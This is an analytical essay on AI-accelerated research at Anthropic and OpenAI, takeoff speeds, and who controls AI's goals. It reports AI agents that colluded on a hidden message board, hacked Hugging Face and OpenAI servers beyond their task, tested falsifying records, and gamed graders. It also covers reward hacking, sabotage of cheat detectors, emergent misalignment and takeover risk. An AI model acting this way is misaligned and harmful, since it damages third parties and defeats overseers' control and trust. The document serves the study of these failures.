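Another survey METR (2026) published in May shows the same difficulty. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own employees gave lower figures than any other group, which METR suspects is because they remembered past studies in which people overestimated their gains from AI.

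Even if the 12-fold figure is correct, a whole company may speed up much less than one person does. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay written before METR's report, estimated that AI made engineers 1.6 times as fast but made overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to finding better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of overall progress. The rest comes mostly from more computing power and data.

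The same reasoning applies to the polls, assuming that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally and that algorithms account for 70% of progress. If the two inputs can replace each other moderately well (an elasticity of 1), 12 times the labour makes algorithmic research √12 ≈ 3.5 times as fast, and overall progress 0.7 × 3.5 + 0.3 ≈ 2.7 times as fast. If they replace each other poorly (an elasticity of 0.5), algorithmic research becomes 1.8 times as fast and overall progress 1.6 times. Both results fall within METR's range of 1.3 to 3. The employees' estimates are weak evidence, but they are consistent with a doubled pace.

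Anthropic's code output gives a more objective figure. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR (Kwa (2026)) calculated in July that this implies researchers were more than twice as productive, if each line was as useful as before. In a simple model, coding makes up a third of research and combines with other work in the same way that labour combines with computing power in the example above. Eight times as much code then gives 8^(1/3) = 2 times as much research.

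Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions. AI can write longer programs than a person would, so eight times as many lines might contain much less than eight times as much useful work. Kwa's figure also measures what each researcher produces, and overall progress should rise by less than that. His calculation, made four months before METR reported a doubled pace, therefore made such a pace more plausible but could not establish it.

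### What Anthropic kept private

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including much of the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on the removed evidence. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

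Publishing all the evidence might still not have settled the matter. METR writes that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine them. For example, METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data or computing power would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding of these limits changed several times as more information arrived, so it is not confident that it would have noticed an important one.

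Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining the speed-up would help competitors go faster too, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He also said the information was commercially sensitive.

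Both reasons can be true, and together they leave sponsors in an awkward position. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that same month, and anyone who bought them would be helping to pay for the research without knowing what was making it faster. A sponsor who wanted Anthropic to slow down if AI became the main driver of progress would have to rely on the company and a few outsiders with access to report when that had happened.

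Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's earlier estimate, published in its August risk report, put the speed-up from AI at less than double. The private version gave a central estimate only slightly under two and added that the true value might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one important indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, since Anthropic also thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that the speed-up was well below double.

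METR also published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day. METR agrees with Anthropic that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI-driven research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading the November assessment. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, she says Anthropic seems to have crossed the level that its safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

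Such thresholds help a company keep control in a fast takeoff only if someone notices in time that they have been crossed. If METR's suspicion is right, Anthropic's models crossed the early-warning threshold about four months before an outside group could say so publicly. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stands against its safety policy and what new precautions it is taking.

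### The laboratories' own measures of automation

Anthropic has tried to measure directly what AI does in its research, which the overall pace of progress does not show. It estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude, its family of AI models, "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put that share at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude models made the ratings, so an error in how Claude judges its own work could distort the trend.

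Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would be leading the company's internal research by the middle of 2027 and might plausibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. But the easiest work to automate usually goes first. The automated share could rise quickly to 80% or 90% and then stall on the decisions that AI makes badly, which would limit the overall speed of research, as in Liang's model.

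According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, that last part might be judging which goals are worth pursuing. Claude can work out how to solve a vaguely described engineering problem, and it can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but it is still much worse at this kind of judgment. This fits METR's finding that AI mostly assists, and it suggests that high scores on well-specified tasks are weak evidence of when people will become unnecessary.

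Anthropic also tests how well its models could substitute for its researchers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for the later Mythos 5 and 62.8% for the unreleased Model 2. The rise to Model 2 is large, but the earlier fall of 4.5 points suggests that one model's score is not a reliable sign of the trend. It is also unclear whether a model that scored 100% could run a research programme, because someone has to specify a test before a model can pass it.

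OpenAI describes its progress by the jobs its AI can do rather than in percentages. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company has built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and choose what to study. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The two companies' measures can't be compared directly, but people still choose the goals at both companies, and neither has claimed that AI now develops its successors alone.

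### The case that the feedback is too weak

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks that measures based on tests give a misleading picture. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their employees' real work. One common measure of AI is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given success rate. At an 80% success rate, this length grew inside OpenAI between June and October 2026, but far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's well-known chart of task lengths predicted, so the gap between forecasts and real work widened.

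Naam's explanation is that a benchmark needs tasks a computer can grade, and such tasks are tidier than most research. This can matter a lot. For example, if a project has ten steps and an AI succeeds at each one 95% of the time, it completes all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). The AI would score 95% on a benchmark of single steps but fail at about two projects in five.

The same calculation is a reason to be careful with Naam's conclusion. If success at each step rises from 95% to 99%, success at the whole project rises from 60% to 90%, so performance on real work can lag behind test results for a long time and then catch up quickly. Slow growth from June to October is good evidence that AI was not close to replacing OpenAI's researchers, but it is weaker evidence about the following year.

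METR's findings and Naam's conflict less than they seem to. METR claims a doubled pace only for well-specified tasks and is less sure about broader ones. Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, because the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Anthropic might also be ahead of its competitors in using AI for research. The remaining conflict is over what the index measures. METR says the focus on checkable tasks may lead it to overestimate progress, but it also reports that the index has sometimes understated real-world effects. Naam's data cannot show whether the index overstates or understates progress at Anthropic.

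Another objection is that even if AI has sped up research, the acceleration may not sustain itself as ideas become harder to find. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed this question in a July 2026 note for METR that introduced a new economic model of AI-driven research. They wrote it more than three months before METR's assessment of Anthropic, so they could not consider its results.

METR's assessment partly answers this objection, since it found no sign of strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic. But METR did not observe AI improving itself on fixed hardware. It ruled out *faster* growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, though the amount of computing power may still have grown. Spending on AI agents and the number of employees can also change. The assessment therefore gives no direct estimate of r, the returns to software research, and the acceleration might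 stop if these inputs stopped growing.

A large speedup is not necessarily self-sustaining. Suppose AI coding tools halve the time every project takes, but later versions are no better at research than the first. Progress would double in speed and then stay at that rate. A continuing explosion requires each new generation of AI to speed up research by a further substantial amount. METR has measured one large increase and thinks more could follow, which it regards as a significant risk rather than a prediction.

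### How forecasters reacted

According to Mowshowitz, the report led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. He changed his view only slightly, because he thought Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying much the same thing. He places the acceleration several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts AI that can improve itself without people less than a year away, but acknowledges that the estimates might be wrong or a bottleneck might appear.

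The AI Futures Project's leaders still forecast an early takeoff in their more recent updates, and Naam disputes both those forecasts and the original scenario. Both sides can find support in METR's work. Progress on well-specified tasks at Anthropic has sped up roughly as the scenario requires, but tasks in OpenAI's real work have lengthened much more slowly than it requires. Forecasters have to judge which trend will matter more when companies try to automate the last parts of research.

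### How far a doubled pace is from a hard takeoff

If AI keeps improving at twice the old pace, ten years' worth of progress takes five years. Fitting it into six months would require 20 times the old pace. Nobody knows how much progress separates AGI from superintelligence, but unless it is very little, a steady doubled pace gives something much closer to a soft takeoff.

What matters is how the pace responds to further progress. Let x be the progress made since October 2026, measured in years at the old pace, and let v be the current pace, which starts at 2. Then dx/dt = v. The table shows three simple possibilities, which are illustrations rather than forecasts:

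| As AI improves | Pace in April 2027 | Pace in October 2027 | Time for ten years' worth of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pace stays the same (v = 2) | 2 | 2 | 5 years |
| Every two years' worth of progress adds 1 to the pace (v = 2 + x/2) | 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.5 years |
| Every two years' worth of progress doubles the pace (v = 2 × 2^(x/2)) | 3.1 | 6.5 | 1.4 years |

The third case becomes a hard takeoff if ten years' worth of progress is enough to reach superintelligence. About a third of that progress happens in the first year and the rest in the next five months. In April 2027, the pace would be 2 in the first case, 2.6 in the second and 3.1 in the third. METR's present range runs from 1.3 to 3, so an equally uncertain measurement six months later might not distinguish between the cases. After a year the difference would be much clearer, but by then only about five months would remain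 in the third case.

Other evidence could help distinguish the cases sooner. The most important would be AI making major contributions to training new models without people, which METR did not find in October. Another would be AI showing better judgement about which research to pursue, which Anthropic still sees as a weakness in Claude. Naam's main objection would be much weaker if the tasks that AI completes in real work also began to lengthen as fast as those in tests.

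Evidence from outside the index would also help. Cunningham and his colleague Nate Rush have examined public records of discoveries in mathematics, algorithms and computer security for signs that AI has made them more frequent. OpenAI has published a history of its base models' perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word of a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose between ten equally likely words. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI proposed perplexity as a way to track progress. It is harder to distort by training for particular tests, but it doesn't show whether a model can do research.

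Anthropic's Models 2, 3 and 4 finished training within about three months of one another. That does not mean each one helped to build the next, since their training may have overlapped and people may have planned all three beforehand. If each new model did begin to contribute heavily to its successor, and the intervals between generations kept shrinking, one of Ord's conditions for runaway growth would be closer to being met.

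METR's assessment took 11 weeks, and publishing it took another week. In the third case, Anthropic's pace would rise from about 6.5 to about 12 during an assessment that began in October 2027. By the time Anthropic's managers and investors received an accurate description of its initial pace, the company would be moving nearly twice as fast.

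## The Hugging Face incident and whose goals AI systems follow

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being asked to. The third premise of the argument about sponsors is that a system will pursue goals its sponsor and developer did not want, and the incident is an unusually well-documented example. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) both appeared on 26 August. METR wrote its report with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

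### What the agents did

OpenAI had given the agents a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back some data, called a flag, as proof. Companies run such tests to find out what their models can do and what safeguards they need. The agents were supposed to be cut off from one another and from the internet.

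Many of the tasks were impossible. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that nobody could break into about 30–40% of the programs through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

Agents stuck on these tasks found a place to leave each other messages. Within hours they worked out how to produce the correct flags without breaking into the programs. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they expected a grader to reject any flag obtained without a break-in. They began looking for ways to fool the grader, which led them to Hugging Face, where they gained control of dozens of servers and copied some private data.

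By METR's count, about 1,200 agents used the message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The scale surprised Cotra (2026), one of METR's investigators, who says in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had assumed a few agents had escaped separately, or that one agent had created several helpers.

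METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to reveal how the grader worked rather than to steal answers, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for answers. Either way, the aim was a passing score, and the attack did not help achieve it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

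### What the incident shows about the third premise

OpenAI had no use for this behaviour. A score obtained by cheating doesn't measure hacking ability, and OpenAI's investors gained nothing from an attack on another company. The agents also understood what people wanted. METR read the reasoning that the models wrote before acting and found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined anyway. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part.

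In one case, an agent stopped because it recognised that it should not harm a real company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as if someone with authority had approved the plan. A system can therefore recognise what its developer wants and still act on something else.

This is not enough to establish the third premise, that the system's goals will be wrong, because the agents' behaviour varied with the agent and the setting. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from copying private data. OpenAI later repeated this kind of test with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, and found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. If the model had one fixed aim that overrode everything else, changing its instructions should not have made so much difference,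 unless the model was hiding the aim.

There was also no takeover under way. When Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, some wrote that they would wait until access returned. Others spent the next six days breaking into OpenAI's own research systems, where they gained administrator control of a group of computers. OpenAI stopped the tests in response to a security alert on 19 July, then locked away the research model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. METR did not study whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances.

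So humans kept control, but they acted late. An OpenAI team had noticed agents using a message board in late May, about six weeks before the attack, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. In a hard takeoff, a generation of models might last less than six weeks. OpenAI says the monitoring it already used elsewhere would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it was not running on these tests.

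OpenAI's own goals also influenced what happened. Patel (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, reports that the company was training the model to work with other agents and to persist with problems that seem impossible, such as mathematical conjectures unproven for decades. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication started when the model applied its teamwork training to situations where it was supposed to work alone. A developer that valued knowing when to give up would probably have produced a less dangerous model.

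### How training can produce goals that nobody chose

OpenAI trained these models partly by reinforcement learning, with a grader that scored their attempts at tasks. A grader can only score what it can measure, so the score is a proxy for what the developer wants. Getting a high score in an unintended way is called reward hacking. OpenAI's best-known example is an agent in a boat-racing game that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. In a more recent case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package obtained the original, submitted a copy and received a high reward.

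Impossible tasks make the problem worse. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a task and cheats in ten of them, always successfully. If half of the 990 honest attempts succeed, then 495 of the 505 rewarded attempts, or 98%, are honest. If the task is impossible to do honestly, only the cheats are rewarded, so training on it reinforces only cheating. Patel writes that OpenAI sometimes gave its models impossible tasks by accident, such as tasks that needed internet access when the models had none. OpenAI found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe the system's limits became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that training had reinforced them.

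Penalising cheating may not solve this. Suppose an undetected cheat scores one point and a detected one loses a point. A crude cheat that the grader catches nine times in ten scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points on average, while a subtle one that it catches one time in ten scores 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8. Training would remove the crude cheat and strengthen the subtle one, and the developer would see fewer detected cheats. According to a summary of recent lectures by Christiano and Wiblin, models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

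It is also hard to tell what goal a model has acquired. A model whose goal is high scores, one whose goal is pleasing its users and one whose goal is finishing tasks by any means might all earn the same reward in training and behave differently only in new situations. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents spent days trying to pass a check that didn't exist. They did what they expected a grader to reward, which was neither what OpenAI intended nor what its actual grader rewarded.

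Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they rate highly. According to Spider's Web's *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega* (2026), he now warns that machines have mainly learned to score well.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can also change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the training data. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Emergent Misalignment* by further training OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

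The model gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time on eight selected questions. On a wider set that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. In BetaKit's *The Hinton Lectures return as AI’s safety cracks widen*, Owain Evans, who led the research, says the results included praise for dictators and malicious advice.

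In a control, the researchers used the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code to use in a computer security class. The misaligned answers almost disappeared. The model had apparently learned from what the code implied about the assistant's intentions, and not just from the code itself. In another version, the model gave misaligned answers only when a particular trigger appeared in the question, so a developer who tested it without the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

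Later work found a more worrying form of the effect and some remedies. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about ways to cheat at programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheats, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but its broader misbehaviour fell by 75–90%.

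In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour could largely reverse emergent misalignment. A goal that developers can create by accident and remove with so few examples may be less of a threat than one that resists change. But developers have to notice the problem while they can still retrain the system.

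These experiments make the third premise more plausible, but they do not show that q, the probability that a system ends up with its sponsor's goals, is close to zero. Even in the first experiment, most of the answers remained acceptable, and giving a bad answer is very different from pursuing a consistent goal over months. In both main experiments, the researchers also deliberately set up the conditions for misbehaviour.

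### Whether goals survive from one generation to the next

A takeoff would probably involve many generations of AI, each helping to train the next. Developers already use older models to produce training data for newer ones, and this can pass on more than the data appears to contain. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same underlying model, on 10,000 of the sequences. Lecture slides by Evans, whose group did the work, give an example of the teacher continuing a list of three-digit numbers.

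The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although the data never mentioned animals. Misalignment also passed from teacher to student. When the teacher had become misaligned by training on insecure code, the student gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of questions, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers. This happened even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

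The effect largely vanished when the teacher and student came from different underlying models. Part of the explanation is mathematical. If the two start from the same weights, a small training step that makes the student imitate any of the teacher's outputs also makes it more like the teacher in general, or at least no less like it. A developer that builds each generation from scratch would therefore be less exposed to this problem than one that keeps extending the same model.

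METR did not investigate whether the research model behind the Hugging Face attack would have produced training data for OpenAI's other models. If the model had produced such data, a filter for suspicious text might not have been enough. The incident showed how persistent a trained tendency can be. OpenAI erased the agents' first message board when it rebuilt the affected system in early July, and new agents had created another by 8 July.

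One experiment with a teacher and a student doesn't show what would happen over dozens of generations, but even a small risk of losing the intended goals in each generation could add up. If each system with those goals had a 5% chance of producing a successor without them, and nobody restored lost goals, the goals would have a 0.95^10 ≈ 60% chance of surviving ten generations and a 0.95^50 ≈ 8% chance of surviving fifty.

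Suppose that people check every generation and, when the goals are wrong, correct them 20% of the time. In the long run, the chance that a generation has the right goals settles at 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.05) = 80%, so even fairly unreliable repair prevents the steady decline. Without repair, cutting the loss from 5% to 1% per generation would leave a 61% chance of the right goals after fifty generations, and that chance would keep falling.

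The figures are only illustrations, because real goals can be partly right and one generation's errors might make errors in the next more likely. But they suggest why speed matters to the third premise. People can do the repairs in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one they would have to leave most of the checking to AI systems. A system with the wrong goals has a reason to protect them (the idea of instrumental convergence), so repair might stop at the first generation that went wrong.

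### What developers can do about goals

Developers have some success in getting models to behave as they want, for example by training them on written principles. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues (2022) had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to a list of principles, then rewarded answers that the model judged to follow the principles better. Sponsors could in theory give a system their goals this way, if somebody could write those goals down.

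In a stronger test in 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deception, trained two models to reason about written rules against acting covertly. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) reports that covert behaviour fell from 13% to 0.4% of tests in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other. The training also made the models more likely to recognise that they were being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

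AI systems can also do some alignment research. In an August 2026 study, AI agents that plan and run experiments reduced ten alignment failures. This gives reason to hope that alignment research will speed up along with everything else in a takeoff. But automated research works best on failures that somebody already knows about and can measure, and an agent might learn to score well on the measure without fixing the failure.

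METR's investigation is less encouraging about automated alignment work. Its staff had six days to study about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to read most of them. METR found that the copies made errors no competent human researcher would have made and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. One copy wrote that a malicious act might be less worrying because the other agents on the message board had approved it. METR saw no sign of deliberate lying but was not confident that it would have detected any.

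After the incident, OpenAI said it would reward models for recognising broken tasks and stopping safely, teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents, and train them to stay within their original task and permissions. OpenAI had planned to release its next major model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October 2026 but shelved it. According to Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

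The decision is evidence both for and against the third premise. OpenAI could not yet reliably give its most advanced model one of the simplest goals a developer might want, which is to do only what it has permission to do. But OpenAI detected the failure before release and acted on it, despite having a commercial reason to go ahead. It had announced the new training only about a month earlier, so the result is little evidence of how well that training will eventually work.

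### Christiano's lectures

In November 2026 Paul Christiano argued in the Hinton Lectures, a series of public talks on AI safety in Toronto, that these failures could soon lead to catastrophe. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking only for himself. He had been the main defender of gradual takeoff in the earlier debate with Yudkowsky, and he now says his most obvious forecasting mistake was expecting slower progress.

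Christiano thinks there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He defines a takeover as a situation where AI systems pursuing goals decide what happens on Earth, and a person trying to stop them would be as helpless as one trying to stop the US military. This definition doesn't cover a sponsor who uses an obedient superintelligence to dominate everyone else. His figures therefore cover only the case where sponsors lose control, and the total danger from a takeoff could be higher.

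Some of the figures come from the lectures and others from an interview with Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*:

| Event | Assumption | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover within a year | None | Closer to 10% than to 1% |
| Takeover within a year | Developers go at full speed without precautions | Significantly more than 10% |
| Superintelligence within a year | No slowdown | About one in three |
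| Takeover | People build AI in the fastest and easiest way | Something like a coin flip |

He gave no period for the coin flip, though *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) takes it to mean the next three years. The estimates are roughly consistent. If there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, and superintelligence built in a hurry leads to a takeover half the time, the risk for the year is about 17%. That is higher than his overall estimate of about 10%, which allows for developers slowing down.

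Christiano admits that no quantitative model or set of similar past events supports these numbers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano expects rapid progress partly because of hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, and METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. In his second lecture, he asked what would happen if AI research made a jump like the one in mathematics (BetaKit, 2026). He acknowledged that AI research is messier and depends more on computing power. The compute bottleneck could therefore still limit such a jump.

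Christiano thinks the Hugging Face attack followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences, he thinks, are that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. METR's evidence supports the first point. Agents looked for ways to falsify their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small, successful tests of this, but wherever the agents explained themselves, the reason they gave was to fool the automated grader. Christiano thinks a more capable system with an equally narrow aim might go further, because people who can correct its score or switch it off could keep it from succeeding.

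He also told Patel that no single current approach to alignment has more than a 50% chance of letting people control a superintelligence. Several approaches together might do better. If three each had a 40% chance and were independent, the chance that at least one would work would be 1 − 0.6^3 ≈ 78%. But they are unlikely to be independent, because most rely on graders that a superintelligence might fool. Christiano's remaining hope is that AI systems will solve the problem during the intelligence explosion, but the systems doing that work would already have to be trustworthy.

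A sponsor's choices may still matter. Christiano thinks the risk depends on how fast people build AI and how well developers protect their models from theft. He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until security is better, which he thinks could take six to twelve months. He concedes that few people share this view.

### Replies to Christiano

Some of the reaction concerned how closely the incident resembles a takeover. Spider's Web takes the warning seriously but observes that this is still not Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, since no model tried to exterminate people. The article also explains that Christiano's argument doesn't depend on a model hating anyone. But the difference in ambition is important, because about 700 agents with extensive access used that access to look for clues about a test.

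Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with most of what Christiano says. He thinks many people will mainly dispute the claim that a similar incident with a much stronger model could escalate until nobody could reverse it. He lists several ways it might end better. The AI might get its reward and lose interest in further control, or decide the risks were too great. It might use its control over its own rewards to change itself, perhaps for the better. People might also notice in time.

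The first of these possibilities depends on the system's goal. An agent whose goal is to pass one test has little use for a company's computers once it has passed, but one whose goal is to keep receiving high scores has a continuing reason to prevent anyone from taking back control. We can't tell from the July incident which kind the research model was, because the agents never found the general method they were looking for to fool the grader. METR doesn't know what they would have done next, since a large share of them stopped running at about the same time on 12 July, for reasons it could not determine.

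## OpenAI and its funders: who sets the goals before a takeoff

OpenAI decided how to train and test the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but its funders paid for the work. Even if a superintelligence would ignore the people who funded it, they have years before it exists to choose a developer and to speed up or slow down that developer's work. Some of OpenAI's funders have been much more successful at this than others.

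### From donors to investors

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people would almost certainly develop powerful AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. That December they and several colleagues founded OpenAI as a nonprofit, with pledges of $1 billion. The donors wanted a laboratory that did not have to make a profit and a counterweight to Google, which had bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014.

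Donors own no shares, so their main power is to stop giving. Musk stopped during a dispute over a planned for-profit arm. He wanted majority ownership of it, and the other founders refused. He left the board in February 2018. OpenAI later said he had given less than $45 million and the other donors more than $90 million, together roughly a seventh of the pledge.

OpenAI needed billions for computing power, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn at most 100 times their money, with the rest going to the nonprofit. Altman described the worry behind such limits in 2020. If OpenAI succeeded, he said, it might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning everything of value that anyone starting from here could ever reach. He thought it would certainly not be okay for one group of investors to have that. Not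 For Private Gain, a coalition of OpenAI's critics, quotes his remark in an open letter.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and, according to Fortune (2025), more than $13 billion in total. It wanted technology to sell. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) records that OpenAI wrote at the time that building a product would mean changing its focus, so it would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Just over three years later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it has been a product company ever since. The Decoder notes that Microsoft reportedly had a claim to about 49% of OpenAI's profits, but it had no seat on the board.

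### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did. Legally, the structure worked as its designers intended, since the directors owed their duty to the mission and could act against the investors' wishes.

OpenAI's investors wanted Altman back but had no votes on its board. Microsoft offered jobs to him and to any employee who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them also stood to make money from a planned sale of their shares. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The board couldn't run the laboratory without its researchers, and Microsoft had the money and computers to rebuild it elsewhere.

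This dispute is poor evidence of who would win a similar one during a takeoff. If AI systems did the research, a walkout by 700 people would be a much weaker threat. Power would shift towards whoever controlled the computers and the model weights.

### Documents written with AGI in mind

OpenAI also tried to settle in advance what its funders could claim if it succeeded. In its for-profit company's operating agreement, it warned investors that they might lose everything and would be wise to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation". One reason it gave was that it would be hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world".

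Money might lose its role if machines made everything cheap, or if whoever controlled the machines ignored existing property rights. Either way, an investor could own much of the most valuable company in history and get little for it. The agreement's warning was about the value of a financial claim, not about losing control of the system. The agreement also put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit, which makes sense only if OpenAI could still direct its AGI.

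OpenAI's profit cap depended on nearly the opposite assumption about money, because a limit on returns matters only if the returns are worth having and courts can still enforce the limit.

Under its contract with Microsoft, OpenAI could end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology by reaching AGI, and OpenAI alone decided when it had. According to Fortune, this may have given OpenAI leverage over Microsoft, which reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely. The companies also needed a more definite test than the one in OpenAI's charter. Willison cites a report that their 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only once OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

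By that test, an AI could do dangerous things long before it could earn enough to count as AGI. The clause was meant to keep a powerful technology out of a sponsor's hands, but it would have worked only if OpenAI recognised and declared AGI in time and still controlled it. In a takeoff lasting weeks, the two companies might still be arguing over the profit forecast when the system became superintelligent.

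In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. The promise applies before a takeoff, while people can still choose what to do, and under it, whether the winner is careful matters more than who wins. A funder that took the promise seriously would have to accept that its money might end up helping a competitor.

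But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival qualifies, and it has never publicly invoked the promise. Not For Private Gain (2026) found the promise still on the company's website in September, with little indication of how OpenAI now regards it. OpenAI's *Our principles* (April 2026) says the company may change its operating principles and will be transparent about when, how and why it does.

### The 2025 restructuring

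By 2024 investors wanted ordinary shares with no cap on their returns, and this time they attached conditions to their money. The Japanese investment company SoftBank approved $22.5 billion on condition that OpenAI finished its restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). OpenAI also needed Microsoft's consent to restructure. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* says OpenAI could lose up to $10 billion if the restructuring was not complete by the end of 2025.

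OpenAI had also planned to end the nonprofit's control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after what it described as discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have opposed the conversion. The states' involvement kept the nonprofit in charge, though the investors still got their shares.

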